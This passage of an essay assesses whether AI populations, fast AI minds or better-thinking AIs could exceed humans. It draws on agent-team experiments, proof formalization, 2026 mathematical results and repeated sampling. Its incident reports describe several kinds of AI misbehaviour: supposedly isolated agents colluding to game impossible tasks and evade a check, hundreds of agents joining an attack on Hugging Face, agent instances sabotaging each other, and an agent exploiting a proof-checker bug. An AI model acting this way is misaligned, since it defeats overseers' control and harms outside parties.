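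Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during their game, so Kasparov knew his opponents' thinking while they didn't know his. Yudkowsky concedes that this makes the game substantially weaker evidence.

The game is also a poor model of the standard population, in which every member would be as good as the champion. The corresponding match would be 5,000 Kasparovs against one. It is hard to see how the 5,000 could do worse than a single Kasparov, since they could always let one of them play alone. Any team of equals can likewise match its best member by leaving the job to that member, though real teams don't always do this.

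### What copying changes

AI copies overcome the first of Yudkowsky's limitations entirely, and about half of the second. If an instance studies a position and is then copied a hundred times, every copy starts with its analysis. Merging the copies back into one mind is harder, and in practice they report to each other in writing, as people do.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call the resulting loss a "coordination tax". They studied AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A single agent has everything it has learned so far in one memory, but members of a team have to share what they know through messages, and some of it gets lost. Thinking faster doesn't reduce this loss. A discussion that takes a human company a week would take AI instances running at 50 times human speed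 less than three and a half hours, but it would use the same share of their working time.

Copies of an AI may share the same goals, which Bostrom lists among the benefits of duplication. Companies go to great lengths to get their employees to work toward the same goals. But instances of one model can have conflicting aims if they have conflicting instructions, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows. Three instances of the same model were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others. They soon took each other for saboteurs and began sabotaging in return. With the most capable model, Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but with two older models most runs ended by force or never settled.

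A harder problem to solve is that copies think alike. When 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity swamped it with 2.4 million job requests in one run, of which 117 succeeded.

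In the formula, this kind of duplication means a low λ. A thousand human researchers working separately on a problem will try a fair number of different approaches, while a thousand copies with the same instructions may try only five. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. An organizer can also create variety by giving each copy a different assignment. Different assignments reduce duplicated effort, but they do less to prevent mistakes that every copy is prone to make, since a reviewer with the same blind spot will probably miss them too.

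### When teams beat single agents

Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software engineering and planning in a game. Agents worked alone, in parallel without contact, as peers, under a coordinator, or in a mixture of the peer and coordinator structures.

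The results varied widely with the task. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team under a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On web research, a team of peers did 9.2% better. On the planning task, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already got more than 45% of a task right. Agents working without contact amplified errors 17.2 times by the researchers' measure, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. The researchers could predict the best structure from features of the task in 87% of new cases, although their model explained only a little over a third of the variation in how well teams did.

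These numbers are discouraging for anyone who expects a crowd of AIs to be unbeatable, but Kim and colleagues studied a narrower question than the one about the standard population. They measured what happens when a fixed amount of computing is divided up. Every team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had only a slice of it. The standard population has a million full-sized budgets, so its members can divide the work without any of them getting less computing. The planning result carries over better than the rest, because extra budgets don't help when the steps have to come in order.

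Adding members to a team also makes coordination harder. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because everyone has to keep up with everyone else. A team of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight members, 499,500 for a thousand, and about 500 billion for a million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests for the same effect in teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, token use per agent rose until coordination accounted for most of it. These results measure token use, not the quality of the applications, and the best team size won't always be eight because it depends on how the team organizes its work.

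Anthropic's experiments went up to 80 agents. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents with assigned places to search found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated group found three times as many per token, but about half of its finds lay outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Inside those areas, the two methods were comparable, though they had only 12 flaws in common. The group's members built their own tools and began to specialize, which is some evidence that copies can diversify given time and a way to talk.

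When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss doesn't affect what another finds. In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. Agents running two older models wrote hundreds of contributions that conflicted with each other, and abandoned most of them. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files, so they barely collaborated. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, both shared code and got it accepted. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one in charge as CEO, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

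The third experiment tested whether groups use what their members know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option, while the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. Human committees fail in the same way, by talking mostly about what everyone already knows. But the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that models get better at working in groups as they improve. Top-human-level instances would presumably be as good at it as the best human collaborators.

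### Two very long proofs

The largest successes of agent teams so far are in formalization, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional directions from one researcher. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

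The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which maps all the statements and how they depend on each other, so that an agent can see what still needs proving. The problem had been poor organization rather than the model. Improving organization is the second of Bostrom's two ways to strengthen a collective.

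Two months later Anthropic repeated the job with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. The agents had general-purpose tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes, but they had no Prove2Me and no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as before, using a third as many tokens and producing a proof a seventh as long.

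Too much else changed between these two runs to work out λ from them. The second team had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove, and 47 results from the first project to build on. The token count gives some indication of how busy the agents were. A third of the original six billion tokens is two billion, or two million per agent, which is about 19 tokens a second over 28.7 hours. Fast models can write ten times as quickly. Some of the agents' time must have gone on running the proof checker, and some probably on waiting for work.

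In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished an even bigger formalization, that of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof that the list is complete fills about 15,000 pages by around a hundred mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The agents began with a blueprint of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published with the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The agents did more than transcribe the proof, since the project turned up 34 notable departures from the published record that needed resolving, one of which required an alternative route, and produced a new result in group theory.

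Teams do well here, even though 80 agents couldn't make a decent game, partly because a computer checks each piece, so one agent's error can't spread to the rest. Another reason is that the steps of a known proof no longer have to come in order. A separate project, FormaTheoria, formalized four theorems on the way to the same classification. 韩 (Han, 2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese news report, that the project contains 30,298 statements, with a longest chain of 458 that each rest on the one before. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those beneath it, no number of agents could finish more than about 66 times as fast as one. But when the statements are known in advance, one agent can prove number 400 on the assumption that number 399 is true, while another proves number 399. The original mathematicians couldn't do that, because nobody had thought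 of number 399 yet. Working in parallel made FormaTheoria only 4.2 times as fast, partly because changes that could affect the whole project were still made one at a time.

Formalization is therefore close to the best case for numbers. The Next Web reports in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem by hand says we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's success. He has a point, since Wiles had already supplied the ideas. But much useful work consists of carrying out a known plan with many checkable parts, and these teams do it far faster than any human group. Fifteen people took six years to formalize just one of FormaTheoria's four theorems.

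### Agents that organized themselves

People set up the team in all these cases, but in July 2026 one formed that nobody had intended. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, with each agent supposedly isolated from the others. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning, but there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were unreliable.

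Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they worked together to find a way to get a passing score anyway. One agent became the main coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often delegated parts to others. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. They reached milestones that METR judged none of them could have reached alone. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

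The agents coordinated better than the game-building experiments would suggest, and they did so within days, without a manager or a platform. Their common goal surely helped. They also duplicated a lot of effort. Much of their effort went into trying to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place, which suggests that large numbers don't protect agents from a mistake they all share.

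The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that the agents' shared discoveries may have let them succeed at an attack that would otherwise have failed, and that current evaluations don't measure what groups of agents can do. A developer could test a model carefully, find it no better than a good human professional, and still not know what a thousand instances could do once they were in contact.

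## What it would mean to think better than any human

A thousand instances working together may achieve far more than one, but each still thinks only as well as a person does. A quality superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, would think vastly better than a person. "Vastly better" is hard to define, so he explains it with two comparisons.

He compares people with other animals. Chimpanzees have no complex language and make no plans for next year, and neither more time nor more chimpanzees would change that. A quality superintelligence would be ahead of us in roughly the way we are ahead of chimpanzees.

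Bostrom also compares people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. Someone with congenital amusia can hear normally and be very intelligent, but can't recognize or hum a simple tune. Other people manage most things in life but find social situations baffling. Bostrom takes such cases to show that these abilities depend on specialized circuits in the brain, and that general intelligence is a poor substitute for them. If so, there may be other abilities that nobody has, because our ancestors never evolved the circuits for them. For example, people can take in a crowded room at a glance, and a different kind of mind might take in a million-line computer program just as easily. Bostrom speculates that philosophy has progressed so slowly because human brains are unsuited to it, and that even our greatest philosophers can barely do it.

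Vinge also used a dog to illustrate his "strong superhumanity", the kind that speed alone can't produce. He asked whether a thousand years of a very fast dog's life would "add up to any human insight". At 50 times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in twenty of ours. Vinge didn't argue for an answer but clearly expected it to be no. He admitted it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

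Later in the same essay, Vinge made a point about immortality that also applies to fast minds. He thought a mind that never grows in capacity can't usefully live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. An instance in the standard population experiences 3,000 years in 60 calendar years. If Vinge was right, the benefits of speed eventually run out unless quality also improves, although an operator could delay this by restarting from a fresh copy.

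### Is quality just speed and memory?

Some people deny that quality is a separate form of superintelligence. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation, which he modeled on a person following rules with pencil and paper. Given enough time and paper, a person can carry out any calculation that a computer can. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person could eventually work through the thoughts of any possible mind, including a superintelligent one, so minds could differ only in speed and memory. Bostrom himself notes that people can solve every computable problem in this way.

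The physicist David Deutsch defends a more ambitious version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person can come to understand anything that has an explanation. A machine might be faster or remember more, but people can make up for that with technology. The science fiction writer Greg Egan calls a similar idea the "General Intelligence Theorem". In his fiction, any mind past a certain threshold, which dogs fall below and humans are well above, can understand whatever any other mind can, if it has enough time and memory.

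Nobody has proved Egan's theorem outside fiction. The pen-and-paper argument does prove something, but a simple calculation shows that it has little practical use. Say you wanted to simulate the famously quick mathematician John von Neumann, and one second of his thinking took one calculation for each of about 10^14 synapses, which is probably far too few. At one calculation a second, you would need about three million years to reproduce that second. An hour of his thinking would take 11 billion years, which is not much less than the age of the universe.

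Yudkowsky replies that someone who simulated von Neumann with pencil and paper would still not understand linear algebra. The simulation would answer questions about it correctly, because von Neumann understood it very well, but the clerk doing the work would only be copying and adding numbers and might know no mathematics beyond long division. The philosopher John Searle used a similar story, about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, to argue that computers don't understand anything. Yudkowsky allows that there may well be understanding somewhere in all that paper, and concludes only that running the computation doesn't make the clerk as smart as the mind being computed.

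This seems right, and it seriously weakens the pen-and-paper argument. Deutsch's version is stronger because it is about explanations, and the clerk could presumably learn linear algebra. But that is a claim about what people can learn, and it doesn't follow from anything Turing proved. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once. Notes help, but nobody can combine two facts written on different pages without thinking of both together. An idea with fifty parts that make sense only in relation to each other might be beyond us, or we might always find a way to break such an idea into smaller pieces. We have been good at this so far, which is some evidence for Deutsch's view, though we wouldn't necessarily know about the ideas we had missed.

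The risk argument hardly depends on who is right. The rules for playing perfect chess fit on one page: follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, then work backward to find the best move. In principle, anyone could do this with a pencil, but Kasparov would still beat nearly all of us. Similarly, if an AI could outthink humanity, it would help us little that we could understand its plan given a few million years, whether or not we called the difference "speed and memory".

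### How good is the chimpanzee comparison?

Humans' lead over chimpanzees may come partly from better minds and partly from books, schools, tools and a population of eight billion. If most of it comes from culture and numbers, the comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence of what those can do than of what a gap in quality can do.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including by using technology. Human intelligence has barely changed over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. A baby from ancient Rome could become a programmer if raised today, a job that didn't exist in Roman times.

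The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the strongest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit, in northwest Greenland, who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors were just as intelligent, but they could make neither for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them. Henrich also describes an experiment in which chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half took the same tests. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from others.

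That result is striking, but two-year-olds are still developing, and most adults would beat a chimpanzee at arithmetic. Learning from others also depends on the abilities of the individual brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son. After nine months she had not learned to speak, while the boy had begun to imitate her noises. Gua had access to American culture but couldn't make much use of it, whereas the Polar Inuit, who had lost part of their own culture, took it up again as soon as somebody showed them how.

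Our lead over other apes depends on both brains and culture. A brain three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the visible difference. Bostrom gives more of the credit to brains, pointing out that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond any ape's, so membership in a giant civilization can't be the whole explanation. But he concedes that this evidence is hard to interpret, since such bands also inherit knowledge from many earlier generations.

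In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky considers whether the human advantage was a one-time gain. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold, such as being able to pass on what they learned, and no other threshold like it remains. A mind somewhat better than ours might then gain only somewhat more, just as reading slightly better brings a much smaller gain than the invention of writing did. The chimpanzee comparison can't rule this out, but it doesn't support it either, since nothing about chimpanzees suggests that culture was the last such step, and they show no sign of knowing that culture was possible.

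The comparison therefore shows that a modest-looking difference between brains has had enormous consequences at least once. The next difference might not, so the comparison is too weak to establish that a quality superintelligence would obviously win.

Because people vary more in techne than in intelligence, Jebari and Lundborg expect machines to take a long time to pass through the human range, and they think human organizations could keep control of AI. They wrote before AI companies began training models on most of what people have written, which gives the models a large part of our techne from the start. AI has moved through the human range quickly in mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a report from the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026, notes that leading models struggled with arithmetic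 three years earlier and nearly matched the best high school students a year earlier. By the time of the congress, they were solving problems that had been open for decades.

### The mathematics of 2026

When an AI solves a problem that has defeated people, it may have succeeded because it thought for longer than they did, or because more copies of it worked on the problem than people had. Success for either reason wouldn't show that the AI thinks better than people. An AI that succeeded with less thinking than people had already done on the same problem would be better evidence.

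OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 comes close to this. The company posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, the work of a model it hadn't released. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and the model solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Most of the results came from a single prompt.

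These results are useful as evidence because most of them took so little computing. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each one used between 1 and 20 million tokens. Epoch AI equates a person's working day with 240,000 tokens, so that is between four and 83 working days of human thought. Many mathematicians had spent longer than that on just one of these problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her.

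This would be hard to explain by speed or numbers. If 4,000 very good mathematicians each spent up to four months on a well-known open problem in their field, nobody would expect a few hundred of them to solve theirs.

Open problems are a biased test for comparing the model with people, because they exclude every problem that people have already solved. The model may also have solved problems that happened to suit it. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, had expected something like this from mathematics in general. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős didn't know could solve many of the obscure problems and leave a difficult core that would show the limits of our knowledge.

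AI has been solving famous open problems as well as obscure ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where you can try many things and need only one to work.

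On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter, which lie in a vertical strip, are exactly on the strip's center line. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that this result differs from the earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, whereas the earlier problems may have been famous ones that happened to be easy for AI. A week before the proof, forecasters expected one around 2035.

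The Riemann proof is stronger evidence than the October papers against the idea that AI only solves problems that suit it, but weaker evidence on quality, because speed, number and human help also contributed to it. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No person could have written that much in the six weeks between the first and last steps in Alpöge's timeline. Alpöge also guided the work throughout. By his own account, he steered it to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he didn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill at using AI and how much from better models and more computing, though surely both contributed.

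### New ideas or old ones?

Many experts recognize the parts of proofs written by machines, though some find the proofs strange. If a machine were thinking in a way that no human can, we might expect experts in general to find its proofs strange.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first thoughts about the October papers. One was Roman Sauer, whose favorite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, a distant branch of mathematics. He found the trick in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions "deeply creative". The method was known, but he hadn't thought of using it on either problem.

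Another October paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width, however narrow. Leech and colleagues quote one assessment of the originality of the ideas as "nothing much", and the paper itself presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Leech and colleagues also quote Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. This is a good argument against judging quality by the novelty of the ingredients, because if the ingredients had been available for years and every expert thought the result was out of reach, combining them was the hard part.

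Moshkovitz reacted very differently to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, calling it "alien craziness" in a text message to her husband. The proof relies on a code (a way of representing information with redundancy) built by a bizarre recursive construction. She knew the codes that people had tried before, and this one was completely new.

The Riemann proof seems to be somewhere in between. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an easier relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method depends on functions that vanish several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that Claude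 proposed imitating this with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. The chain would need √X links to deal with the primes up to X, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. He expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at this. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he had been preparing to tackle this problem since he was a student, so he is well placed to know what was surprising.

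Much of this looks like known methods applied with a breadth that no person has. Top-human-level AI could have this advantage too, since it is capped at the best human level in each field separately. No human is the best at ergodic theory and also at geometry, number theory and the rest, but a single instance of such an AI would match the leading expert in each. On a problem that needs six fields at once, it could beat every living mathematician without exceeding the best specialist in any of them.

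Deutsch could call this a difference in memory, and he might be right. The "alien" code looks less like a difference in memory and more like one in quality, in the sense of Bostrom's comparisons, though one construction that startled one expert on the first evening is weak evidence. When Aaronson wrote about the October papers, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs.

The effort to understand AI-assisted results is a decent test of whether people are universal explainers. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three such results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. Alpöge had tried generating a written version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, then started writing a guide with the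 help of three AI systems. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the second draft appeared two days after the announcement and is 265 pages long. It reduces the problem to 13 statements in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them.

This is encouraging for Deutsch, since it suggests people will eventually follow the argument. But Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, while finding them took six weeks. In the meantime, people are relying on AI to explain what AI did. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. She got a clear statement of one of its key steps only by asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which pieced it together from claims scattered through the paper.

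### Counting coffee mugs

In the same month as the Riemann proof, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test on which the best AI models still make silly mistakes. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers wrote 544 questions like these, in groups of four closely related ones, and tried them on 18 models.

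The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Given four attempts, each of the five could also get at least one right answer in every group of questions, so their problem is mostly that they are unreliable at things they can do.

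The exam was built from AI's failures, so it makes AI look bad, just as a list of unsolved problems makes mathematicians look bad. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. A system that miscounts mugs may still be good at mathematics, and one that proves the Riemann hypothesis may still be bad at other tasks.

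But the mistakes follow a pattern, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols. Vinge's dog should lead us to expect this, because a mind that doesn't see the steam in a picture can't make up for it by thinking about the picture 50 times faster. In this case, though, people have the ability that the models lack.

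So real AI is not uniformly at the level of the best humans. It is worse than ordinary people at some visual tasks, while djbinder calls it "superhuman" at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. Its performance also varies within mathematics. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians whose reactions Proofs and Prompts collected, thought the October write-ups varied wildly in quality. Another, Nicholas Williams, pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures are, which is a different skill from proving them.

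This doesn't refute the capped version of the risk argument, which only assumes its cap for the sake of argument. As a prediction, the cap has already failed in at least one part of one field. Anyone who still finds it reassuring needs a reason why proving theorems is special. The best candidate is that a computer can check proofs, so developers can train a model on millions of problems and check each answer. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky worries that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of making better AI. Breaking into a computer also has a definite test. Long-term strategy and winning people's trust lack such a clear test, and success in mathematics is much weaker evidence about how soon, or whether, AI will be better than the best humans at those.

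## Whether speed and number can produce quality

A population of AIs that think only as well as people might still build something that thinks better. Bostrom used this possibility to argue that his three forms of superintelligence differ less than they seem to. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he distinguished a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, the tasks it can do after building whatever it needs. For example, you can't lift a car, but you can make a jack and then lift it. The three forms differ in direct reach, since a collective is especially good at work that divides into parts and a fast mind also does well at work that can't be divided. But each form could eventually build the other two, so Bostrom concluded that their indirect reach is the same.

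Applied to the standard population, the argument goes like this:

1. The population can do any intellectual work that the best humans could do with the same time and resources.
2. With enough time and resources, the best humans could build a mind that thinks better than any human.
3. The population has enough time and resources.
4. So it could build such a mind, and then get it to do anything that such a mind can do.

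The short version of the argument assumes that time and resources are sufficient and that human-level ability is enough to build better minds. Its last step also assumes that the new mind would cooperate. AIs that built something much smarter than themselves might lose control of it, which is the same problem that people face in the risk argument.

The argument also applies to humans. If people could build a superintelligence, then humanity already has the same indirect reach as one. Genewein and colleagues face this problem in defining artificial superintelligence, because the experts it has to outperform could in theory match it by building one first. They avoid the problem by giving the experts only ten years and the technology of 2010. Sharing a superintelligence's indirect reach therefore means little unless we know how long the building would take, which depends partly on speed, since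 a mind running at 50 times human speed does a century of thinking in two years.

People built the programs that now outdo them at Go and at open mathematical problems, which is decent evidence that human-level ability is enough to produce superhuman ability, at least in some fields. But nobody has built a machine that outthinks us at everything. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, an online post, reports Yudkowsky's view that emulations of human geniuses could "very likely" produce one by experimenting on copies of themselves. One reader objected that the first human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person and stay that slow for decades. The output speeds of current models make this unlikely, but the reader was right that the argument relies heavily on speed.

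### Thirty thousand attempts

The simplest way for a population to outdo its members is to try the same thing many times. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt (q) | 100 attempts | 30,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
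| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 3% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each attempt at a problem takes a month of thought and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a lone scientist would need 2,500 years to make 30,000 attempts. In the standard population, 3% of the instances could make that many attempts in under 15 hours, and at least one would probably succeed. In practice no single person would ever solve this problem, so the population would appear to have an ability that people lack.

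Experiments with language models show how much repeated attempts can help. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed records of two older models that had tried each of a set of competition mathematics problems 10,000 times. The smaller model solved 27% of the problems on an average attempt, but solved 98% at least once. The larger model, with nearly nine times as many parameters, solved 48% on an average attempt. If someone could pick out the right answers, the smaller model with thousands of attempts would easily beat the larger one with a single attempt.

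Repeated attempts bring diminishing returns, though. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the chance of failing at any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. But the average over many problems improves much more slowly, because the early attempts solve the easy problems and leave those where q, the chance of success per attempt, is tiny. If there are enough very hard problems, the share still unsolved falls in proportion to k^−α, where α depends on how common such problems are. At α = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

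Repeated attempts may never solve some problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes proofs for a computer to check. It solved 59 of 672 university competition problems with 64 attempts each, and 93 with 2,048 attempts each. We can't tell which of the other 579 it would solve with a million attempts and which have a q of zero. Stronger models would solve far more of them, but any model may be unable to solve some problems however often it tries. A crowd of 30,000 different people has an advantage over 30,000 copies of one mind, because someone else may have a chance at a problem for which one person's q is zero.

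Making more attempts is also useless if nobody can recognize a success. Bay and Yearick looked at a third model, a very small one, which had made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. It got the right answer at least once on 88% of them. Without an answer key, an obvious way to choose is to take the model's most common answer, but this was right for only 45% of the problems and barely improved after about 64 attempts. A vote among copies tends to select the answer the model is most likely to give, so if that answer is wrong, adding votes makes it win more reliably.

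Programmers can test their code, but a diplomat with 30,000 draft treaties can't try them all to see which one keeps the peace.

The instances could review each other's work, but even excellent reviewers have trouble finding rare successes. Suppose a reviewer recognizes every good idea and wrongly approves one bad idea in a thousand. From 30,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, it would approve about three good ideas and 30 bad ones. A second round of review would remove most of the bad ones, unless the new reviewers made the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do.

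Large numbers also make a flawed checker riskier. If each attempt has a small chance of fooling the checker, the same formula gives the chance that at least one of them will. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. (Some of the other agents tried to alert the organizers, and eventually staged a boycott.)

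### Learning from slow thought

Repeated attempts can solve a problem without making any instance cleverer, but training can make the gain permanent. The best example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search then explored where those moves led. Because the search examined later positions, it usually found better moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices, so it could immediately suggest moves that had previously taken a long calculation to find. These better suggestions let the next search go deeper into the good moves, and the cycle repeated.

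AlphaZero is about as clear a case as we have of speed producing quality. Its basic design stayed the same throughout, yet it became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could produce their own training data in a similar way, but warn that simply training a model on its own output can make it stagnate or get worse. AlphaZero avoided this because the search improved on the network's output before the network learned from it, and because the rules of each game determined who had won.

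The nearest equivalent for language models is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the kind of reasoning that succeeded. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the argument by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training had made the models more likely to solve problems they could already solve, but they had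 lost some solutions they used to find only rarely. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because Yue and colleagues checked the hardest grade-school problems that one original model got right and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, whose success rate with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training. The test had only 30 problems, so this is a drop of one problem and only weak confirmation.

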